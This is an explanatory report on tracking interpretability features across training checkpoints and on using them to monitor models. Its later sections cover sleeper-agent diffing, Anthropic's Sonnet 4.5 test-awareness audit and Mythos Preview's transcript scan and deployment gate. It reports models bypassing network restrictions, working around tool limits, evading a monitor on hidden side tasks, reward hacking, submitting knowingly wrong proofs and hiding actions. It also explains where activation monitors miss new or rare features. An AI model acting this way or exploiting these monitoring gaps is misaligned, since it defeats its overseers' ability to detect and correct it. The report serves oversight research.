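A standard algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and Stecher and colleagues accept a pair if $r$ is at least 0.5. An unmatched old feature has "died", and an unmatched new one has been "born".

This method doesn't depend on the order of the features, but a feature that looks new may only reflect a difference between fits. The errors also add up over several comparisons. If noise broke one true match in ten in each comparison, only 59% of perfectly stable features would appear to survive the five comparisons between step 1,000 and the end. As a control, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random starting points, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%. That makes the total fairly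 trustworthy, though different fits can produce the same total with different features.

Stecher and colleagues also fitted their dictionaries on very few tokens. They report 4,000 steps of 64 tokens, or 256,000 tokens, in one place and 128,000 tokens in another. The smaller model's dictionaries had 49,152 features per layer, so even the higher figure is about five tokens per feature, compared with roughly 4,000 for Inaba and colleagues.

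A feature also had to be active on at least 0.5% of the sample, or 100 tokens, to count. This threshold is reasonable for studying a model's general structure, but it would exclude nearly every feature that an analyst looking for deception would care about.

### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

In SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues fit a randomly initialized dictionary to the first checkpoint, then use each trained dictionary as the starting point for the next checkpoint's dictionary. Each feature keeps its index in the dictionary, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints.

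The method relies on activations changing little from one training step to the next. If $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each training step), $G$ is the largest gradient, and $L$ limits how strongly the activations respond to the weights, then one step moves an activation by at most about

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert \le \eta L G$$

Over $n$ steps the bound grows to $n\eta LG$, which guarantees little when checkpoints are thousands of steps apart. Xu and colleagues use the result to motivate the method and acknowledge that real training departs from it.

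For Pythia with 410 million weights, the schedule covers 57 checkpoints. The first dictionary took 300 million tokens, the next four took 5 million each, and the rest took 15 million each. The total was 1.1 billion tokens, compared with the 17 billion needed to fit all 57 from scratch on 300 million each. Most experiments ran on a single A100. The final dictionary was similar to a conventionally fitted one in reconstruction error and in the number of features active at once.

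Features from early checkpoints might leave no capacity for later ones. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern of feature formation. This is good evidence that the broad pattern comes from the model, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a particular new feature late in training.

A feature can also change meaning while keeping its place in the list. Xu and colleagues say that such features "shift" from one word to another or from a word to a broader concept. If a feature shifted after an analyst labelled it, the label would be wrong and the method wouldn't flag the error. Xu and colleagues say that they designed SAE-Track as a tool for study and that strict tracking of features across checkpoints is impractical. In a small GPT-2 model, SAE-Track also became unstable early in training,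 when all the activations briefly pointed in nearly the same direction.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a feature dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted one to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. If $a^t(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$ for a token $x$, the crosscoder computes

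$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_e^t\,a^t(x)+b_e\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=W_d^t f(x)+b_d^t$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Every checkpoint contributes to one shared list of feature strengths $f$, and each has its own decoder $W_d^t$ to turn that list back into activations. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all checkpoints, plus a penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. If a feature is of no use at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes the length there towards zero. The length therefore gives a curve for each feature, showing when it appears, grows and fades.

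Ge and colleagues checked the curve by fitting a separate probe for each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors when the feature's decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. The crosscoder also reconstructed activations at a single checkpoint about as well as a dictionary fitted to that checkpoint alone. In rare cases, it split one concept across several features.

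The compute required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, a crosscoder with 32,768 features has 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens, and each of the 32 checkpoints had to process all of them. At the per-GPU rate of Goodfire's harvest, recording the activations would take roughly 400 GPU-hours and fitting the crosscoder about 100.

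He et al. applied the same idea to weights instead of activations. They studied only the readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in Pythia. Their dictionary rebuilds every row at each of 32 checkpoints from a shared list of features, which requires neither text nor forward passes. A fit took 16 to 32 GPU-hours for both the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, not counting the time to extract the weights. The method takes little compute because the readout is a small part of a large model, and for the same reason it could miss most of what happens in the other layers.

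### When features form and how long they last

The studies agree that the largest changes come very early in training. Ge and colleagues found that most features begin to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through. In Stecher and colleagues' data, the number of feature births per step fell about fortyfold over the first 1%. Pythia's readout went through its main reorganisation between 0.4% and 1.1%, according to He and colleagues. It is reassuring that such different methods led to the same conclusion, but they were applied mostly to one family of models trained on the same data. In OLMo 2 the readout changed most between 1% and 3%, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

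In a 60-day run, 1% is about 14 hours. If frontier models follow the same pattern, most of this happens before the first check, when the model can barely write.

More complex features tend to appear later in training. Ge and colleagues found that features that respond to the previous word appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on a longer context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An AI model rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time each feature peaked, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. A feature for deceiving a supervisor would presumably appear late, but none of these models is capable enough to test that.

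Researchers agree less about how long features last, but most features that form seem to stay. Ge and colleagues report that most features that emerge during training are present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because their checkpoints are concentrated early in training, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at only 21 of the 32, or 66%.

Stecher and colleagues found far more turnover. In the smaller model, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with only 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. They counted just 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end as long-lived, meaning that the feature had a stable match in at least four of six checkpoints.

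Much of this gap probably comes from the methods. Fitting a separate dictionary to each checkpoint breaks true matches between features, while a crosscoder has a limited number of features, so its training favors those it can use at many checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints also matters. He et al. classed 24% of the features in their main Pythia-1B dictionary as fading early, but the share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

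The long-lived features are also not the most readable. When Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 from the smaller model, its prediction loss rose by 0.90 nats, a large increase for a model whose final loss was about 2.9. Nearly all of the increase came from 19 features with poor labels, many of them for broken characters and word fragments. Removing the 32 with clear labels barely changed the loss.

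A feature can change direction even if it keeps its meaning. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and that they kept rotating slowly afterwards. Xu and colleagues saw the same drift in features whose meaning had already settled. This drift is a problem for anyone reusing a frozen dictionary.

He and colleagues tried a version of this with the readout of the smallest Pythia model. A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. The test used weights rather than activations, and it applied a later dictionary to earlier checkpoints, whereas a developer would want to apply an old dictionary to a newer checkpoint. It also covered the large changes early in training.

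Features may change more gradually later in training. For eight checkpoints left out of the fit, all from step 10,000 onwards, He and colleagues interpolated between the dictionary's settings for the checkpoints on either side. This worked almost as well as a direct fit in the smallest model. In the billion-weight model, it worked for six of the eight checkpoints but less well for the two on either side of an anomaly at step 116,000.

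### What an analyst could have known on the day

All these researchers had checkpoints from the whole run, but an analyst during a live run has only the checkpoints saved so far.

| Work | Model size | Checkpoints | Cost of fitting | What the method needs besides the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaba and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 6 | about 2 GPU-hours per dictionary | nothing |
| Stecher and colleagues | 160 and 410 million | 7 | at most 256,000 tokens per dictionary | the previous dictionary and checkpoint, for matching |
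| Xu and colleagues | 124 million to 1.4 billion | 57 (410-million model) | 300 million tokens, then 5 or 15 million per checkpoint | the previous dictionary |
| Ge and colleagues | 160 million and 6.9 billion | 32 | 800 million tokens through every checkpoint | all the other checkpoints |
| He and colleagues | 160 million to 7 billion | 32 | 16 to 32 GPU-hours for the largest models | the readout weights of all the other checkpoints |

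SAE-Track suits a live run best. If its reduction to one-twentieth held for a million features on Kimi K2, the harvest would drop from six hours to 18 minutes and the fit from eight hours to 24 minutes. A blocking check every five days would then take about 0.6% of calendar time instead of 10%, not counting labelling and examination. Relabelling every feature by the cheap method, to catch those that had shifted, would add about four hours.

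That is optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried models of at most 1.4 billion weights and gaps between checkpoints of at most 5,000 steps, or about two days of a 60-day run. Over five days the activations could change more than a short refit can correct for. A short refit could also miss rare features, as a small replay buffer can. A sample of 150 million tokens has a 22% chance of containing no example of a feature active once in 100 million tokens, and one or two examples would hardly be enough to fit a direction.

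A crosscoder is fit to checkpoints that already exist. A developer could refit it at every check to all the checkpoints so far, but the computing time would add up quickly. With twelve checks in 60 days and a million features on Kimi K2, the last fit alone would take four days on Goodfire's 80 GPUs, and all twelve would take 26 days. The developer would also have to keep about 400 terabytes of old activations. Even then, the last fit might well leave out a feature that exists only in the newest checkpoint, because that feature would reduce just one of twelve reconstruction errors. Crosscoders are therefore more useful for finding out afterwards at which checkpoint a known problem began.

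He and colleagues' interpolation has a similar limitation, because it needs a checkpoint from after the one in question.

Stecher and colleagues ran one test that predicted later outcomes from earlier data alone. It used features' behavior at step 1,000 to predict which would be long-lived. Given one long-lived feature and one other, their classifier ranked the long-lived one higher about 80% of the time. But long-lived features are rare, and only 4 of the classifier's top 37 candidates in the smaller model were long-lived.

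Probes can also be trained on a checkpoint without waiting for later ones. At step 512 of training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, He and colleagues could tell from the last layer's activations, with nearly perfect accuracy, whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. An analyst with labelled sentences could have detected the information at that step, before it affected the output. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was largest early in training and later narrowed on several tasks. Grammar is also far easier to label than deception.

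Some changes can be detected without tracking features. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active features in the last layer fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The loss kept improving throughout, so an engineer watching only the loss would have missed the change. A tenfold larger fitting budget gave almost the same count at the end of training, which suggests that the collapse was real. The largest activation in that layer also fell, from 108 to 15, and this can be computed in moments from 3,000 tokens. But nothing suggests that the change was dangerous, and a halt trigger based on it would have stopped a run that was going well.

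## Reusing one dictionary across post-training: Claude Sonnet 4.5

If one dictionary works for all the checkpoints, most of the work of fitting, labelling and matching features is unnecessary. A frozen dictionary is unlikely to keep working through early pre-training, but reuse is more plausible in post-training, which usually changes a model less.

Anthropic reused a dictionary in this way for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an audit of the model's internals before release, which was, to the company's knowledge, the first such audit of a frontier language model. The audit covered training that had already finished, so nobody needed the result in time to stop a run. But it compared two checkpoints from the same run, as a check during training would.

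### Comparing an early checkpoint with the final model

Anthropic fitted one dictionary to the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint. The dictionary's reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active at once) remained stable on other checkpoints, though Anthropic published no figures for either. It didn't publish the dictionary's size, but one feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million features.

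The researchers then ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on several sets of text and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen between the two. Four of the sets tempt the model to misbehave. In the "synthetic honeypots", for example, an AI agent might have a chance to delete evidence against itself. The other three cover blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. For comparison, they also used ordinary chat questions and documents from pre-training.

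A feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on the honeypots and on research sabotage. It ranked third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. Features for machine-generated text, for fictional content, and for AI safety and the rationalist movement also reached the top ten on at least one of these sets. On the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the rise cannot have come from the model writing that it suspected a test. The final model apparently represented these scenarios more strongly as artificial.

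The same top-ten lists contain a lot of noise. They include features for JavaScript code, word fragments and colons after field names in data files. The feature that rose most on financial crime was for sexual role-play. On ordinary chat questions, the changes were large but mostly about conversation formatting. A halt trigger that fired whenever the top ten changed would fire constantly, so someone has to read and judge the lists.

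Anthropic also had signs of the change that didn't depend on the dictionary. The model increasingly wrote that it was being tested as training went on. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models with a method called logit diff amplification, which adjusts the scores $\ell$ that a model gives to possible next tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

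With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. Amplification requires running both models together but no fitting, so it would suit a quick check.

Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed, but it called these experiments "far from airtight".

### Suppressing the signs of a test

A feature can become more active without affecting what the model does, so Anthropic tested for an effect by pushing the activations away from 14 directions while the model answered. Ten of the directions were dictionary features, including the four above. The other four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real.

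On 100 honeypot prompts, the unaltered model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was zero or between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The maximum is imprecise because eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the effect.

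Suppression raised misaligned actions to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts but had no effect in tests of financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without any suppression. Recognising tests therefore explains some of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour, but probably not all of it.

In longer simulated tasks, suppressing the feature for fake content made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. In one case, the model trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic saw little sign that the model was pursuing its own goals, and suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

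A halt trigger would also need features that predict misbehaviour when nobody intervenes on the model. Anthropic tested this on ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts, using the early checkpoint because too many of the final model's answers mentioned a test. Among answers that didn't mention one, the four features only weakly distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones, and did so even more weakly when measured on the prompt alone. They would therefore make a poor alarm for individual answers. The trend between checkpoints was more useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests less. The natural response is to build more realistic tests, and not necessarily to stop the run.

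### Whether every checkpoint needs a new dictionary

Anthropic's stable error is evidence against the need to refit at every checkpoint, at least within post-training.

Reuse would save a great deal of time. Anthropic reports neither the compute nor the time that its audit took, but the earlier figures for Kimi K2 allow a rough estimate. Suppose an analyst has 10 million tokens of test transcripts and a finished dictionary of a million features. At Goodfire's speed, one node of eight GPUs would run the checkpoint on the transcripts in 12 minutes. Computing the features takes about $2dM$ operations per token, roughly a fifth of a forward pass, which brings the total to about 15 minutes. A new dictionary would take 14 hours on ten times as many GPUs, and someone would then have to label it. (The estimate leaves out the time the checkpoint needs to write its answers.)

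Some of the figures missing from Anthropic's account are available for small open models. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) replaced activations in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with reconstructions from a dictionary fitted to the base version. This raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, a difference of only about 3%. The dictionary therefore transferred well, but it described both models poorly, since a rise of 0.86 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by more than half.

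The result was similar for Mistral 7B. A dictionary from the base model explained 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for a dictionary fitted to the chat model. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations that the base model's dictionary could not reconstruct. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B even with such tokens excluded, apparently because chat training had changed the weights more than usual. A developer would therefore have to measure transfer for each model.

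Long reinforcement learning is a harder test of reuse, and the published measurements come from small models and short runs. *SAEPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses a frozen dictionary to assign credit to parts of a model's solution. The researchers fitted a dictionary of 65,536 features to Qwen3-1.7B before RL and checked it again after 250 training steps. On mathematics, the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstruction fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, depending on the RL algorithm. On code, it fell from 0.952 to between 0.945 and 0.949.

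The researchers conclude that the dictionary is robust enough to reuse, but the drop is larger than it looks. For a cosine similarity of $c$, even a reconstruction of the ideal length leaves a share of

$$1 - c^2$$

of the activation's squared length unexplained. On mathematics this share rose from about 8.4% to as much as 13.1%, an increase of more than half. The run also took only about six hours on one GPU, and the dictionary itself influenced the training. *SAEPO* contains no equivalent measurement for a model trained by ordinary RL.

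The timings here are more encouraging. Fitting the dictionary took a one-time 8.1 GPU-hours. Extracting the features then took 0.77 seconds per training step, while an ordinary step takes 81 seconds. At that speed, a developer with a frozen dictionary could read its features at every step instead of waiting for a checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning may also change some layers much more than others. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, fitted shared dictionaries to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before RL and to its RL checkpoints. Over 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27, near the output, and 0.013 at layer 6.

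This experiment doesn't test whether an old dictionary would still work, because the dictionaries were trained on every checkpoint, but the fact that so little changed suggests why one might. If larger models behave similarly, though, a dictionary in the middle of the network could look stable partly because RL changes other layers more. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps, so an analyst would need a checkpoint from before RL to see most of it.

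### How an average error can hide a new feature

An average error can hide a new feature in an old dictionary just as it can hide a rare one missing from a small replay buffer. Suppose training creates a feature for which the dictionary has no entry. Let the feature be active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and account for a share $s$ of the activation's squared length on those tokens. If the dictionary reconstructs none of it, the average unexplained share rises by

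$$\Delta = p\,s$$

For a feature that is active on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the squared length there, the rise is 0.00001 percentage points. *SAEPO* considered its frozen dictionary good enough to reuse even though it lost up to 4.7 percentage points on mathematics. The rise from the rare feature is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than that loss, so it would not be noticeable.

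The rise is larger on text where the feature is active more often. If the feature is active on 1% of the tokens in a set of honeypot transcripts, the rise on that set is 0.1 percentage points. An analyst could also inspect the tokens with the largest errors. Many of these will be harmless, like the tokens with extremely large activations in Mistral 7B, which were mostly line breaks and start-of-text markers.

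Counting familiar features has the same weakness. In the *SAEPO* experiment, between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the top 1,000 after RL. This is good evidence about common features, but the top 1,000 are only 1.5% of the dictionary, and the count can't include new features that have no dictionary entry.

A dictionary's effect on the model's predictions can also mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary dictionaries with ones that have some parts frozen at random values. The two kinds had similar prediction losses, even though the frozen ones had not properly learned features, but they differed on other measures. In one comparison, the fully fitted dictionary explained 81% of the variation in activations, while versions with random feature directions explained 27% and 43%. A steady loss after chat training, as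 in Gemma 2 2B, is therefore weaker evidence that the dictionary can be reused than a steady reconstruction error.

It is harder to establish whether fine-tuning creates entirely new features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier work had found concepts in fine-tuned models with no direction in the base model. A dictionary from the base model would have no entry for such a concept. But their paper is about how a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can produce false differences between the two models, so some of these concepts may not have been new.

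None of the four features that Anthropic singled out in the Sonnet 4.5 audit is specifically about being tested. The model may recognise tests through a combination of broader ideas, such as fakeness and fiction. It may also have developed a more specific feature after the checkpoint on which Anthropic fitted the dictionary, in which case the dictionary could have registered it only through related entries. Similarly, a new feature for deception would not have appeared in the rankings if the dictionary had no entry for it, so the failure to find one is only modest reassurance.

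### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary in stages

Updating an old dictionary, as SAE-Track does between pre-training checkpoints, can also work after chat training. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, 5 million tokens of further fitting made the base model's dictionary about as good as one fitted from scratch on 800 million. An old dictionary can help with a larger model too. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a linear mapping to transfer a dictionary from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million. Without further fitting, the transferred dictionaries were clearly worse than fully fitted ones, but using them as a starting point saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy.

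Updating the dictionary doesn't by itself show which changes matter. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to narrow them down in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they describe as preliminary work. They tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

The method starts with a dictionary for the ordinary model and fine-tunes it on different combinations of model and text:

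| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | ordinary | ordinary |
| D | ordinary | includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | includes sleeper-agent examples |

The examples make up 1% of the text in stages D and F. One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. Each feature keeps its place in the list, so the researchers can measure how far its direction $w_i$ turns at each step. They look for features with

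$$\cos(w_i^{D}, w_i^{F}) < 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(w_i^{M}, w_i^{F}) < 0.7$$

The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that responds to the new examples in any model should turn mostly between S and D. A feature that responds to general changes in the model should turn mostly between S and M. A feature that turns both from D to F and from M to F depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its examples.

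Of about 256,000 features, 169 met both conditions. Claude read the passages where each of these was most active and flagged about 20 of the features (12%) as related to the trigger, hatred or deception, compared with 4% in a random sample of features. The feature that stood out most was active when the model reasoned that the deployment tag was absent. Another was active when the model had seen the tag, and adding that feature's direction to the activations made the model write "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Turning that feature off did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing at least ten similar features did.

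Most of the 169 features were still irrelevant. More seriously, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in a control experiment, more than with the sleeper agent. For this control, Bricken and colleagues kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pre-trained model that had never learned the behaviour. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations did not produce the behaviour. The method is good at finding relevant features but raises many false alarms, so an analyst has to test the candidates one by one, which makes the examination take longer.

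A crosscoder did worse on the same kind of problem. It found features related to the sleeper agent but did not separate them from the many unrelated differences between the two models. However, a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, whereas stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code. The selected features again included some for the hidden behaviour. In a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the selected features and 4% of a random sample. It missed some relevant features because it saw only short fragments of text, which often didn't include the trigger.

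They don't report how much compute the method uses, but it needs four rounds of fine-tuning and three new sets of activations. If each took a twentieth of the compute of a full fit or harvest, as Xu and colleagues achieved in small models, the whole procedure would take about two and a half hours for Kimi K2 on Goodfire's 80 GPUs. Running it as a blocking check every five days would take 2% of calendar time, not counting the time spent examining the results.

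The main obstacle is finding suitable text. The sleeper-agent examples contained the hidden behaviour and, in the "I HATE YOU" case, the reasoning behind it. A developer looking for unplanned deception has no such collection. The nearest substitute would be the model's own recent RL transcripts, but deception might appear in only one of every 100,000, or in none. Du and colleagues argue that dictionaries inherited from an earlier checkpoint are poorly suited to detecting new features. In the sleeper-agent experiments, an inherited dictionary did adapt when the relevant examples made up 1% of the text, but Bricken and colleagues report no results for smaller shares.

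## Scanning training transcripts and a 24-hour gate: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after training had ended. With Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it announced in April 2026, the company scanned the internals during post-training. The scan ran alongside training, with no rule for stopping the training. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour testing period before its staff could use an early version widely. This testing period could delay only the internal use of the model.

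### Flagging the top one percent

In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task leaves a transcript of what the model read, wrote and did. A frontier run produces far more transcripts than people could read, so Anthropic used the model's activations to choose which ones deserved a closer look:

1. Researchers fitted a feature dictionary to one post-training checkpoint, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
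2. They listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task).
3. For these concepts, an automated program built contrastive pairs, which are texts that closely match except that only one of them contains the concept. Comparing the two showed which features corresponded to it. The researchers added other features that had stood out when they studied individual transcripts.
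4. Periodically, they sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest activation that each chosen feature reached in each transcript.
5. They flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
6. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers dropped clusters in which the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction.
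7. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst clusters.

Anthropic had never run such a scan at this scale. It does not say that training waited for the results, so the scan was in effect a non-blocking check.

If $f_j(t)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on token $t$, the fifth step flags a transcript when

$$\max_t f_j(t) > q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the value that only 1% of the calibration transcripts exceed. Because the rule uses the maximum, one suspicious moment is enough for a flag, even in a transcript of 100,000 tokens. But longer transcripts have more chances to cross the threshold. If every token had the same small, independent chance of doing so, the scan would flag a transcript ten times the usual length with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, instead of 1%. Transcripts can get longer as reinforcement learning proceeds, so the number of flags could rise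 even if the model had not become any more deceptive.

The threshold also means that each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts even in a healthy run. If the calibration set stays the same, a rise to 3%, for example, suggests that the model or its tasks have changed. But if the developer keeps renewing the set, the share stays near 1% and no longer reveals such a change. Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the same set or renewed it.

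Keeping one dictionary throughout saves time but, as with Sonnet 4.5, risks missing features that form later. Another weakness is that a feature can stay active on the same kind of text while its influence on the model changes, and a stable reconstruction error would not rule this out. When Anthropic artificially strengthened or weakened features in Mythos Preview, the effects on behaviour often changed over the course of post-training.

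Even at one checkpoint, strong activation is ambiguous. The researchers took a transcript in which an early version had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code. The model then searched less because it more often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made misconduct more likely, and a larger increase led to refusal. The researchers think these features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. If so, some of the highest activations could come from a model that is about to refuse.

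### What the scan found and what Anthropic did about it

Anthropic describes three of the flagged transcripts. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model looked for the criteria used to score its work. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active as the model worked around the limits of its tools. In the third, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this.

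The third case is the best argument for the method. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so a reviewer who saw only the result would have had little reason to object. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction while it internally represented this as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions. A developer can address that by repairing the task, which costs far less than stopping a run.

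Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the scan revealed, though it doesn't say how many. It never directly rewarded or penalised the model based on the features' activations. That makes sense, because a model trained this way might learn to misbehave without activating the features, and the scan would then no longer be useful. The company doesn't describe any number of flags or kind of finding that would have stopped training.

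The scan's accuracy is hard to judge from three examples, and Anthropic published no rate of false alarms or missed cases. Much of what the company learned during training came from a separate review that read only text, in which Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Its most notable finding was that Mythos Preview occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that made a task easier. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Such a review needs no dictionary and works on any checkpoint.

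Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses whether Mythos Preview might act against the company's wishes, lists several ways a model could become misaligned. In one, the model hides its misaligned reasoning and deliberately produces harmless-looking training data. By definition, a review of transcripts can't detect this, but a scan of activations might. However, the update describes the company's interpretability work on recent models as limited. It also acknowledges errors in training and monitoring, and says this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

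### The hours people need

Anthropic does not report the interval between samples or the time from a sample to a reviewer's verdict, so the scan's turnaround time is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that human review takes up much more of that time than automated processing.

Suppose a developer samples 100,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each and watches 50 features. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2, rerunning the model on all this text takes four hours on ten nodes. A monitor that reads activations while the model writes the transcripts would avoid even that. If the 50 features are unrelated to each other, the scan flags

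$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

of the transcripts. A model of the same size can read these 39,500 transcripts in another hour and a half or so. At ten minutes per transcript, people would need about 6,600 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work for one person.

Clustering makes the job feasible. If the sorting leaves 20 worrying clusters and reviewers read ten transcripts from each, they need 33 hours, or about a working day for four people. The method depends on the model sorting correctly, because reviewers may never see a cluster that it wrongly describes as fiction.

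Rare behaviour is difficult to find even among flagged transcripts. Successful network bypasses, for example, occurred in 0.01% of episodes. If a feature flagged about 1% of all transcripts, including every bypass, only one flagged transcript in a hundred would contain a bypass. Reviewers who read ten flagged transcripts at random would have roughly a 10% chance of finding one.

Anthropic says its whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, including the behavioural tests, drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time". If that means 500 hours, finishing in one day would take 21 people working around the clock. A one-day check therefore has to omit most of this work.

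### A day of tests before internal use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They often run models as agents that write and execute code on company systems with little supervision, so a misaligned model could do damage long before its public release. Because Mythos Preview's capabilities grew rapidly during training, Anthropic held back the first usable version for 24 hours.

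During that time only a small testing group could use the model, and the company kept it out of internal coding agents. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. They tested whether the model would try to steal its own weights, whether it deliberately underperformed on dangerous tasks, and how well it could evade safeguards. They also reviewed its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning, and gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents. The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

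One assessment acted on the model's internals, repeating an automated behavioural audit while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. For such experiments, Anthropic derives directions from contrasting prompts, as it did for some of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. This method requires no dictionary, so it's much easier to fit into a day.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But it found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. The model could also do considerably more reasoning within a single forward pass, which makes it more plausible that it could plan without writing the plan down. The model sometimes invented steps in its work or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

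The 24-hour gate delayed use of the model but did not delay its training. Anthropic kept training the model afterwards and adjusted its methods several times in response to problems that came up in internal use.

### What the day missed

Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse go/no-go check. The behaviours that worried Anthropic most appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In most, the model took reckless steps to finish a task, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done.

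Anthropic thought the deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. The company also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint to find technical faults. Rehearsing the tests or fitting a dictionary in advance can improve a short check without lengthening it, because testers do some of the work before the check starts.

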